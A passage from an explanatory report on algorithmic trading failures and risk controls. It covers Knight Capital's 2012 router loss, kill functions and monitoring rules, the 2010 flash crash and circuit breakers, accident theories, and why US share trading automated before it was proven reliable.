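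Someone who read the emails could also have prevented the loss, since the first arrived almost 90 minutes before the market opened. They would have had to recognise the name of a feature Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, then find the faulty server or keep the router offline.

Comparing the router's output with its input would have stopped nearly all of the unwanted trading, whatever the cause. The child orders for a 300-share parent order, for example, must never buy more than 300 shares in total. A control that kept its own count could have blocked the first child order that broke this rule. If the control had compared the totals only once a minute and stopped the router when it found an excess, Knight would have lost roughly $10 million, its average loss per minute that morning.

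The SEC criticised Knight for having no such control in the router. Varma considers the criticism unreasonable, because code that receives its instructions only from other code does not normally repeat that code's checks. He compares it to making every routine in a program ask for the customer's password again. But Knight's router, unlike a routine that passes a password along unchanged, turned 212 orders into millions that had not gone through the earlier checks. A commenter on Allspaw's post similarly argued for independent controls after the router, because routers have to track fills, cancellations and dropped connections in an unpredictable market.

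A limit on repeated executions, which RTS 6 now requires and FIA recommends, would also have helped. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares. If the router had stopped working on each parent order after 50 trades, the 212 orders would have traded about 1.1 million shares instead of 397 million, and the loss might have been about $1 million.

Knight had a price limit, but it did not cover these 212 orders. The limit stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer at the time the parent order arrived, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid. It excluded orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these had. Even if it had applied, it would not have blocked trades in most of the 154 stocks, because their prices did not move far enough.

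An enforced capital threshold or a rule for disconnecting the router would have reduced the loss but not prevented it, because the firm would have built up an unwanted position before either took effect. The table shows how much each might have saved, assuming the position and the loss grew at a steady rate. The $500 million threshold and the 10-minute response are hypothetical.

| What stops the router | Time | Unwanted position | Loss |
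|---|---|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account | under 1 second | $2 million | about $140,000 |
| A $500 million threshold for the whole firm | 3.4 minutes | $500 million | about $35 million |
| A person who disconnects it | 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | about $100 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | more than $460 million |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates, since a smaller position moves prices less and costs less to sell.

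Knight had actually set the $2 million limit in the first row for the account where the unwanted trades were collecting, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The position grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. The account took in trades from several systems, so to enforce the limit automatically, Knight would have had to label each trade with its source or stop every system that could have produced the unwanted ones.

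A rule for when to disconnect the router might have saved the most money for the least engineering, since staff saw the positions as soon as the market opened. For example, Knight could have told its technology team to disconnect the router if the account exceeded its limit and nobody could explain why within a minute. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance of this kind.

Without a rule, staff have to weigh the certain cost of turning customers away against a loss they do not yet understand, and they may be criticised either way. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight, which critics blamed for not stopping, with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for more than three hours in July 2015 after discovering a fault. A *New York Times* opinion piece called the exchange's halt unnecessary.

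### Checks at every stage except the last

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. These all came before the router, the last program before the market, which had no adequate controls of its own. The router could therefore turn an order that had passed every earlier check into thousands of unchecked orders. Citigroup had much the same problem in 2021, when a bug switched off the checks in its own router.

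Knight had the expertise to add some of the safeguards its router lacked, because it already used them elsewhere. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code, and one trading group's strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits.

One reason was that Knight's review of its controls covered only those it already had. When the Market Access Rule took effect in 2011, staff from compliance, technology and the trading businesses listed these controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. This process could not reveal a missing control. Neither that review nor the later ones covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It would have been better to follow one order through the workflow and ask at each stage what could stop it if that stage went wrong.

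Knight also missed a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery test, a market-making desk accidentally kept using the test data on Monday morning and sent out automatic quotes based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist.

These repairs were sensible, but they only made that particular accident less likely. Knight did not consider more generally how to stop any of its systems from sending bad orders, and it still could not test whether a system was using stale data. A firm-wide threshold built after the October loss could have limited the damage from the router ten months later, even though the two faults were otherwise unrelated.

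In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the Market Access Rule requires. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar mistake. All of them believed that Knight complied, so they would presumably have signed a correctly worded version too. At the time, the firm's written description of its controls still left out important systems. Knight did not add the desk responsible for the October loss until July 2012.

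### The settlement and its critics

In October 2013, after merging with another trading firm, GETCO, Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in 45 minutes, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, releases, risk controls and incident response. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. It also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because many of the unintended orders were short sales of shares that Knight had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow.

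The order is good evidence for the basic sequence of events, because the SEC had to describe the fault precisely enough to support its case and Knight agreed to the settlement. The order is weaker evidence about why people acted as they did. Allspaw argues that engineers should not treat it as an accident investigation, because the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. In aviation, a separate body investigates accidents, but trading had no equivalent.

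He also objects to explaining an accident by listing what people failed to do, because such a list does not show why their choices seemed reasonable at the time. For example, the SEC's order does not explain what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, or why the team thought uninstalling it would help. This is a fair criticism of the SEC's order as an explanation of behaviour, but it matters less for judging whether a particular control would have stopped the stock orders, which depends mainly on how the software worked.

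In its order, the SEC describes the 212 parent orders as having arrived before the open, but also says that uninstalling the new code caused further incoming orders to start Power Peg. It does not explain how these statements fit together or when the team uninstalled the code. Uninstalling it clearly made things worse, but the SEC does not say how much of the loss followed.

Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements about how careless Knight was. Allspaw asks whether readers would think the same precautions more prudent if Knight had lost only $1,000. The $460 million loss shows how much damage the fault could do, but not how likely the fault was. Varma notes that Knight left Power Peg in place and moved its counter years before the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010. He suspects that the SEC listed so many other failings partly because fining a firm $12 million for failing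 to copy one file would have been awkward.

We cannot tell from this case how often a release without a second check goes wrong, because harmless releases rarely leave a public record. The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms found that some still had no formal written procedures for releasing algorithms, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for key steps. Those firms may have gone years without a serious accident, but they could have the same weakness that Knight had before August 2012.

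## Watching live systems and shutting them down

On the morning of Knight's 2012 loss, its staff saw the unwanted positions almost at once but had no rule for when to disconnect the router. Before trading starts, a firm needs to decide what its staff will watch, who can stop a system, and what happens to the shares or contracts the system already holds.

### What staff watch

A monitoring screen usually shows a strategy's position, profit and loss, rejected orders, message rate, and any mismatch between the firm's records and the exchange's. A fault may appear in only one of these. When the strategy in the earlier example missed a report of 200 shares, its profit and message rate looked normal and the exchange accepted its orders. Only a comparison with the exchange's records would have revealed the extra shares.

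A burst of rejected orders may mean that the software has misread a price or that a pre-trade control is blocking a runaway program. A message rate of zero can be as worrying as a very high one, because the strategy may have frozen and left outdated quotes in the order book for faster traders to trade against.

In RTS 6, the European Commission requires firms to compare their records in real time with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms that supply real-time data. The trader in charge of the algorithm must watch the trading, and so must either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. The trader knows how the algorithm should behave but may be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy. The risk staff must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to them. A separate system looks for signs of market manipulation and can deliver its alerts the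 next trading day.

Alerts about live trading must arrive within five seconds of the event. At Deutsche Börse's limit of 250 messages a second, a faulty system could send 1,250 messages on each connection in that time. The hypothetical firm that loses $2 million per minute of malfunction would lose about $167,000 in those five seconds, and another $2 million if someone took a minute to react.

### Who can stop a system

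RTS 6 lets the firm choose who may use the kill function but requires a policy on its use. Compliance staff must have direct access to the function or always be able to reach someone who does. Regulators and exchanges must also be able to reach the monitoring staff, and the firm must periodically test its emergency contact arrangements.

Stopping the system needlessly costs far less than letting a malfunction continue. The invented firm gains $50,000 from automation in a 6.5-hour trading day, so a needless one-hour stop costs about $7,700. Letting a malfunction run for one more minute costs $2 million. If checking an alarm takes a minute, a supervisor should stop the system whenever the chance of a malfunction is above about 0.4%. A supervisor who first has to find a manager and explain the problem could easily use up that minute.

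This is a good argument for letting anyone on the monitoring desk stop a system without asking, but requiring a designated person to approve the restart. The argument assumes a needless stop costs only the missed profit, which is often untrue.

### What happens to the position

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges, though this does not reverse trades that have already happened. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, sent each order. Otherwise, staff might have to cancel everything to be sure of cancelling the bad orders.

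Suppose a firm trades two funds that track the same share index. It buys 1,000 shares of the first at $50.00 and offers to sell short 1,000 shares of the second at $50.03, expecting to make $30 when the three-cent gap closes. Once both orders fill, the position is hedged. If the index falls 1%, the firm loses about $500 on the fund it owns and gains about $500 on the one it sold short. Now suppose an alarm goes off after the purchase but before the sale.

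| Action | The waiting sell order | The remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the strategy | Stays in the book at $50.03 | If prices fall, the software will not lower the offer, so it may never fill |
| Cancel all orders | Leaves the book | The firm owns 1,000 shares without a hedge |
| Disconnect from the exchange | Stays or goes, depending on the exchange's settings | The firm may not know whether it has sold |
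| Trade out of the position | The firm cancels it and sells the shares it owns | The firm has to send more orders while something may be wrong |

If staff cancel all orders and the index then falls 1%, the firm loses $500 on a trade that was supposed to make $30. Selling the 1,000 shares immediately at a bid of $49.98 would have cost $20. If the alarm had gone off a moment later, after both orders had filled, cancelling everything would have done little harm.

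Trading out is cheap here because the position is small. Under the square-root formula described earlier, selling 100 times as many shares would move the price about ten times as far. In a crash, there may also be hardly any buyers. Trading out through the system that set off the alarm is risky too. One solution is a separate, simple program that keeps its own record of what the firm owns and can only reduce positions.

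RTS 6 requires firms to have alternative arrangements for managing their orders and positions, to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to review and test these arrangements every year.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC investigated the "flash crash", as it became known, and released their final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

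Their account begins at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The official report did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that other reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell & Reed had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

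The seller used an automated program. According to the official description quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if much of the volume came from firms trading the same contracts back and forth. FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* puts volume between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon at ten times the average. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes.

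By 2:45:28, buy orders in the book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at CME in Chicago then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME had designed the safeguard for cascades of stop orders, which become live orders once the price reaches a set level. It acts when those orders would move the price too far, which for this contract meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price, as it does each morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

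Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, with some shares trading at one cent.

### Firms that worked as designed

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade in the contract on that day and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behavior and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 made up about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

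The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. While prices were falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the extra contracts. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs who bought futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

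The high-frequency traders bought contracts as the price began to fall. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 of them as the price fell further. To find out whether this was unusual, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the changes in each group's holdings with price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before. The high-frequency traders' pattern during the fall did not differ significantly from their pattern on the earlier days, but the slower market makers' pattern changed.

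The high-frequency firms' software appears to have done what its owners wanted, which was to trade constantly and never hold much. The fund company's program also followed its instructions, which unwisely left out the price. Each firm could have tested its own software thoroughly without finding anything to fix. The crash came from a very large sale combined with buyers who had all sensibly decided to keep their holdings small.

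The official report relied partly on an early version of the same study, so the two accounts are not independent. The data also exclude orders that never traded, so they can't show how quickly firms withdrew their bids. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a dispute over the seller's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers for others to take and never accepted existing bids, which would make the seller less to blame. But Menkveld and Yueshen, economists who studied the program's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

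### Precautions that made the fall worse

That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's private data feeds ran only about 0.008 seconds late on average, but for several shares the data it sent to the public feed was more than 20 seconds late. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) explains that high-frequency firms trade on the fast private feeds and check them against the slower public one. When the two disagreed, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading to avoid acting on bad data.

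Pausing was prudent for a single firm, but when many firms paused at once, they removed buyers from a market that was already short of them. The official report concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash, while later researchers have argued that the data problem was critical.

Stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once its price falls to a set level, can have a similar effect. Suppose one firm's system sells at $9.90 and pushes the price down to $9.85. That triggers a second firm's order, which pushes the price to $9.80 and triggers a third. Each order limits one firm's loss, but firms can't see each other's orders until they are triggered, so none can tell how many more sales will follow.

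A stress test can show that a firm's strategy shuts down safely when its data sources disagree, but the firm's own tests are unlikely to reveal the danger to the market if 50 competitors shut down at the same moment.

### Circuit breakers after the crash

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but the Dow did not fall the 10% needed to reach the first threshold. Within two weeks the SEC proposed pausing trading in any share whose price moved 10% or more in five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*.

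In 2012 the SEC approved two longer-term changes. The first replaced the single-share pauses with price bands, known as limit up-limit down. Shares of most large companies usually can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A band can block a one-cent trade before it happens, whereas a pause triggered by trades begins only after some bad trades have gone through. The second change lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day.

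The CME's five-second pause is the most encouraging evidence that circuit breakers help. Prices turned almost as soon as it ended, even though the fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. FOW reported that the regulators' early findings mention a firm that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. If this was the fund company, it sold more contracts in the six minutes after the pause, while the price was rising, than in the 13 minutes before it. Buyers must have come back, and the pause gave them time to do so. However, this was only one event, and the buyers might have returned anyway. FIA's report adds that the gap between bids and offers quickly returned to normal, but the order book still held far fewer orders than before.

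FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. A pause can give buyers time to notice that a price makes no sense, but it may only delay the fall if the price is dropping for a good reason.

Trading pauses have not always helped. Min and Borch report that pauses on the New York Stock Exchange, before the one in Chicago, did nothing to calm the market. On 24 August 2015, the new price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses in American shares and funds, and traders found it hard to value funds whose underlying shares were not trading. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. The market hit both thresholds on two of the breaker's first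 four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers suspected that investors had rushed to sell before the next threshold stopped trading.

The American market-wide halts in March 2020 are harder to judge because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them. The 7% threshold triggered halts on four days, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time. On balance, the evidence supports short pauses for sudden, unexplained falls, but the case for long halts in a market that is falling on real news is much weaker.

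FIA, a futures industry group, still supported these controls in 2023. It argued that they reduce disruption from sudden price swings, mistaken orders and feedback loops, according to the National Law Review. FIA represents firms and exchanges that would have to follow any rules, and it wanted flexible principles instead of fixed designs. One problem CFTC staff raised in a May 2025 advisory is that a pause or price limit can distort the price a clearing house uses to work out what traders owe one another that day, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Staff Urges Markets to Strengthen Volatility Controls*. The clearing house may then have to substitute its own price.

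### Two theories of accidents

Min and Borch, two sociologists at Copenhagen Business School, use the flash crash to compare two theories of why complex technology fails. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. He called these normal accidents. In his view, extra safety devices may increase the danger, because they make the system more complicated and its operators overconfident.

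The second theory comes from studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. According to this research, these organisations pay close attention to small failures, resist simple explanations, keep in touch with daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever has the most relevant expertise make decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank.

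Between 2017 and 2020, Min, Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly specialist trading firms. They also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades futures using machine-learning models. They interviewed 18 people there, visited three times over a year and a half, and read 324 pages of internal documents.

In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor across both Atlantic cables that linked the trading firm Tyler to its server near Chicago. The server, which was next to the exchange, kept trading normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill function to stop trading. The connection came back about twelve hours later. Staff then checked every order against the firm's records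 and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

Trading firms routinely use the kill function when they are losing too much money. Tyler stopped trading even though its only problem was that it could no longer see what its system was doing. This was a sensible precaution, since a fault could have run for some time before anyone noticed. The cables also show how backups can share a weakness. The network company had laid them far apart so that no single accident would cut both.

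In 2018 Tyler hired a law firm to run a simulated disaster, followed by mock regulatory questioning. In the scenario, several of the system's strategies interacted badly and built up large positions while the usual monitoring was down. Staff had to loosen some of the firm's own controls to make this possible, which suggests those controls offered some protection. The lawyers judged the firm's protections extremely strong, but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

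Min and Borch conclude that each theory is partly right. Good habits can make accidents at a firm less likely and less severe, but even a market full of careful firms can crash, partly because careful firms leave when conditions look dangerous. They suggest requiring market makers to stay in the market more of the time. At the London Stock Exchange, the standard agreement for derivatives market makers required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME's Amsterdam exchange had the same rule, with an exemption for extreme volatility. But a strict duty to keep trading could force a firm to run a system it can't monitor, and Min and Borch accept that any such duty has to let firms use the kill function.

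The study gives a rare view inside a secretive industry, but it is only weak evidence that these habits prevent accidents. It includes no accident rates for Tyler or its competitors. Tyler gave up its anonymity and may have hoped to set an example for the industry. Min and Borch checked its staff's accounts against one another and against documents, and believed its commitment was genuine, but they thought it had probably gone further than most firms. Most of the organisations on which the second theory is based are also public bodies without competitors, while a trading firm that stops more readily than its rivals loses profit to them.

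Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. Min and Borch cite research that counted an average of about 14 small flash crashes per trading day in the United States. Accidents this small are normal, but most go unnoticed. Large ones are much rarer, and a regulator cannot learn from the theory alone whether better controls would make them rarer still.

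### Supervising software that rarely fails

Even at Tyler, staff took almost 30 minutes to use the kill function. The delay did no harm because the trading system was working. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a fault in the trading itself, but Knight's entire loss happened in only 45 minutes.

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying radar operators, asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

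Reliable automation seems to make the problem worse. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers perform two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. They did well in both conditions when watching the engines was their only task. The experiment took place in a laboratory and didn't test professional traders, but a supervisor watching several strategies is in a similar position to the volunteers with three tasks.

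People who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. Suppose a system malfunctions once in 400 days and its monitor raises two false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 800 will be real. A supervisor who dismisses every alarm will nearly always be right, and may be praised for not interrupting profitable trading. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss some slow faults.

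The usual reply is that automatic stops should handle the first few seconds and people should make the decisions that take longer, such as whether the alarm was real, whether the firm needs a hedge, and when it is safe to restart. RTS 6 already divides the work this way in its limit on repeated executions.

This answers the objection about speed fairly well. Min and Borch also conclude that reliable organisations are not enough in automated markets, and that firms need both automatic protection and fast human responses. They cite Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons and argues that when no person is present during operations, the machine itself has to be highly reliable. He says no complex autonomous system has yet been that reliable.

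But somebody still has to supervise the automatic stops, which are easy to neglect because they rarely act, as Citigroup's disabled router checks showed in 2021. Airports occasionally add fake images of weapons to baggage scans so that screeners have something to find. A trading firm could similarly show simulated faults on its monitoring screens at unannounced times. This would keep supervisors alert and measure how quickly they respond, provided that nobody can mistake a real fault for a drill.

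## Whether markets waited for reliability before automating

In US shares, the main control rules came after algorithms had taken over most of the trading. If trading firms had waited to show that the whole workflow was reliable before automating it, tests and controls would have come before widespread use.

### How US share trading became automatic

| Date | Step towards automation | Failure or control |
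|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | Electronic networks execute many trades in Nasdaq shares automatically | |
| 2001 | Share prices move from fractions of a dollar to cents | |
| 2003 | The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) begins to publish its best prices automatically | A trading firm becomes insolvent in 16 seconds |
| 2005 | The SEC adopts Regulation NMS, which favours automatic prices over manual ones | |
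| 2006 | NYSE lets traders reach its posted prices fully automatically | |
| 2007–2008 | | Runaway messages at Credit Suisse; a large loss at MF Global |
| 2009 | Algorithms account for about 70% of US share volume | |
| 2010 | | The flash crash in May; the Market Access Rule in November |
| 2012 | | Knight Capital's loss; the SEC approves price bands for single shares |

Trading in Nasdaq shares was automated first. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), many electronic networks and market makers offered mostly automatic execution before Nasdaq completed its own system in 2002. The Chicago Fed research letter *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) calls the move to pricing in cents a significant catalyst for automation, because the smaller price steps multiplied the flow of market data until people could not keep up with it.

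NYSE relied on people for longer. In January 2005 it took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order at the going price. Other venues often had to respect its prices despite the delay, because the trade-through rule then protected even prices that a person had to honour by hand. Regulation NMS ended protection for manual prices, and the SEC calls this an important reason why NYSE automated. By October 2009 the average had dropped to 0.7 seconds, but NYSE's share of trading in its own listed companies had still fallen from 79.1% to 25.1%. An exchange that stayed manual would presumably have lost customers even faster. The SEC therefore gave exchanges a strong reason to automate five years before it required brokers to check the orders that automation made possible.

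The research firm TABB Group, which the Chicago Fed cites, estimated that algorithms grew from 30% of US share volume in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. Several accidents in this decade could have given firms reason to pause:

- In 2003, an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on, and the firm was insolvent 16 seconds later. It took 47 minutes to find out.
- In 2007, a Credit Suisse trader who was also a programmer changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent NYSE 600,000 messages in 20 minutes.
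- In 2008, the broker MF Global lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader after removing trade limits to make its system faster.

None of these accidents visibly slowed adoption. Many brokers did set price and size limits, and circuit breakers could halt the whole stock market. But by 2009, more than a third of US share trading used naked access, in which the broker made no checks.

Interviews from the time also suggest that reliability was still poor. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 people and firms across the industry. Two-thirds of the firms trading their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange interviewed. Most firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. A few said they could adapt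 old code and have a new strategy trading within minutes. The sample was small, and the interviews do not show how often these accidents happened, but firms that insisted on reliability before automating would hardly have worked this way.

The claim that markets waited for reliability before automating has some support. Electronic networks had been matching orders in Nasdaq shares for years by the time NYSE automated, so exchanges had a track record to judge by. But that record covered only order matching, one stage of the workflow, and was no evidence of whether a particular firm's strategy or limits would work.

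Human traders also made expensive mistakes. In 2002 a Bear Stearns trader entered a $4 billion sale instead of a $4 million one, and more than $600 million of stock changed hands before anyone noticed. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader overlooked a built-in multiplier of 1,000 and ordered $10.8 billion of shares instead of $10.8 million. A firm could reasonably have automated once its software made fewer or cheaper mistakes than its traders, without proving that the software was reliable in absolute terms. But to claim this, it would have needed error rates for both, and no such comparison seems to have guided the industry.

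### Why NYSE automated its quotes

The best-studied step in the table is NYSE's introduction of automatic quoting in 2003. Each NYSE stock had a specialist, a market maker on the trading floor who was responsible for publishing the best bid and offer. Clerks typed in these prices throughout the trading day and were barely keeping up, according to *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011). NYSE wanted specialists to also publish a quote for large orders, so it automated the ordinary one.

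NYSE switched six heavily traded shares on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. Hendershott and colleagues could therefore compare switched and unswitched shares on the same days, which removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market. They followed 1,082 shares for eight months. They could not see which orders came from algorithms, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume as a proxy for algorithmic trading.

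In the most active shares, message traffic rose by about 50%. In the largest fifth of companies, half the gap between the best bid and offer narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), roughly a tenth of its average over 2001 to 2005. Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect in small companies, possibly because nearly all of these switched on the last day, so there was little to compare them with. The income of traders who posted prices rose, although the researchers had expected competition to reduce it. Traders using algorithms were losing less to better-informed traders and kept part of the saving, perhaps because few firms had good algorithms yet.

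The study is strong evidence that automation made trading cheaper in large companies. It did not measure errors, so it cannot show that the new system was more reliable than the clerks. NYSE's rollout is more informative. Starting with six shares limited the damage a fault could do, and specialists could still publish a price by hand at any time and executed most trades manually. But NYSE had set the order of the shares in late 2002, before any of them switched, based mainly on how actively they traded and whether their specialists liked new technology. A bad result in the first six could have delayed the others, but NYSE had not required each share to pass a test before joining the rollout.

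### Races worth £2 each

The rival explanation is that firms automated because being slow cost them money. In *Market structure, incentives, and fragility*, Clark (2014) names competition, technology and regulation as the forces behind high-speed trading, and does not list proof of safety among them. The rewards were large. The Chicago Fed cites estimates that about 2% of the 20,000 US trading firms did high-speed trading and made $21 billion from it in 2008, or more than $50 million each.

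*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured part of this reward directly. Ordinary market data shows only the orders that changed the book, so it leaves out attempts to trade at an outdated price that arrived too late. The study used the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, for the 350 largest UK-listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. It counted a race when one firm succeeded in taking or cancelling a price and others failed at almost the same moment.

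| What they measured in the 100 largest companies' shares | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common margin of victory | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Proportion of trading volume in races | about 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

At £2 a race, winners could make about £1,070 a day on each share and about £107,000 across all 100. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, and that a market design without them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. One such design collects orders for a short interval and executes them together, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage.

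These margins help explain why firms dropped checks. A full set of checks in ordinary software could delay a firm enough to lose many races won by 5 to 10 microseconds. Checks built into a chip are much faster and would lose it far fewer. Faster checks may therefore have helped a good deal to make controls acceptable, alongside the rules that made them compulsory.

The study measures what speed was worth to racing firms in 2015, when they had already been automated for years, so it doesn't show why the first firms automated a decade or more earlier. Most trading volume was also outside races, which accounted for about 22% of it, or 44% under the researchers' broadest definition.

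How reliable a system needs to be also depends on how much its speed is worth. Under the break-even rule, if speed makes automation worth ten times as much to a firm, the firm can tolerate ten times as many malfunctions of the same size. A firm could therefore have thought carefully about reliability and still automated early, because the gains from speed justified a lower standard.

### Small trades go to software, large ones to people

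Better support for the claim comes from markets where firms automate some trades and not others. Funds usually buy corporate bonds from dealers, often by sending several dealers an electronic request for a quote. A person or an algorithm at each dealer answers with a price. The research firm Coalition Greenwich (2024) found that dealers executed nearly 30% of their US corporate bond volume with no person involved. The figure was 57% at the leading dealers and 70% at non-bank firms.

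Since then, algorithms have moved into larger trades. Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) gives Barclays estimates for investment-grade bonds, those with the lowest risk of default. By the end of 2025, about 35% of trades worth $5 million or more went through mostly electronic channels, up from 7% just under ten years earlier. People still handled the other 65%. When funds requested quotes for US investment-grade bonds on the trading platform Tradeweb, algorithms accounted for about 54% of the volume traded.

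Electronic trading has spread less in riskier bonds. 张's *AI悄然入场*, a Chinese news article from October 2026, cites Barclays estimates that 45% of trading in US investment-grade bonds is electronic, compared with only about 25% in high-yield bonds, which are more likely to default.

A trade can be electronic without being fully automated, because a person may still decide on the price and click to accept. Traders also sometimes agree a deal by phone or chat and then enter it on a platform to simplify the paperwork, as Barnes (2026) notes in *Roundtable debate*, and such trades can still count as electronic.

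Electronic trading made up 59% of currency trading in April 2025, almost the same share as three years earlier, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2025). Traders still used the phone or chat for large trades, partly to avoid moving the price.

| Market | Rough size at which people tend to take over | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $3 million to $5 million | Barnes |
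| Investment-grade bonds at Morgan Stanley | $12 million, the most its algorithm can trade | Treasury & Risk |
| Euros for US dollars | about 70 million | The Finance Hive |
| US dollars for Canadian dollars | about 40 million | The Finance Hive |

The currency figures come from The Finance Hive's *The Electronification Journey* (2025), which summarizes a meeting of traders in London and does not give the currency unit. Some traders reported these amounts, which are not an industry standard and change with market conditions.

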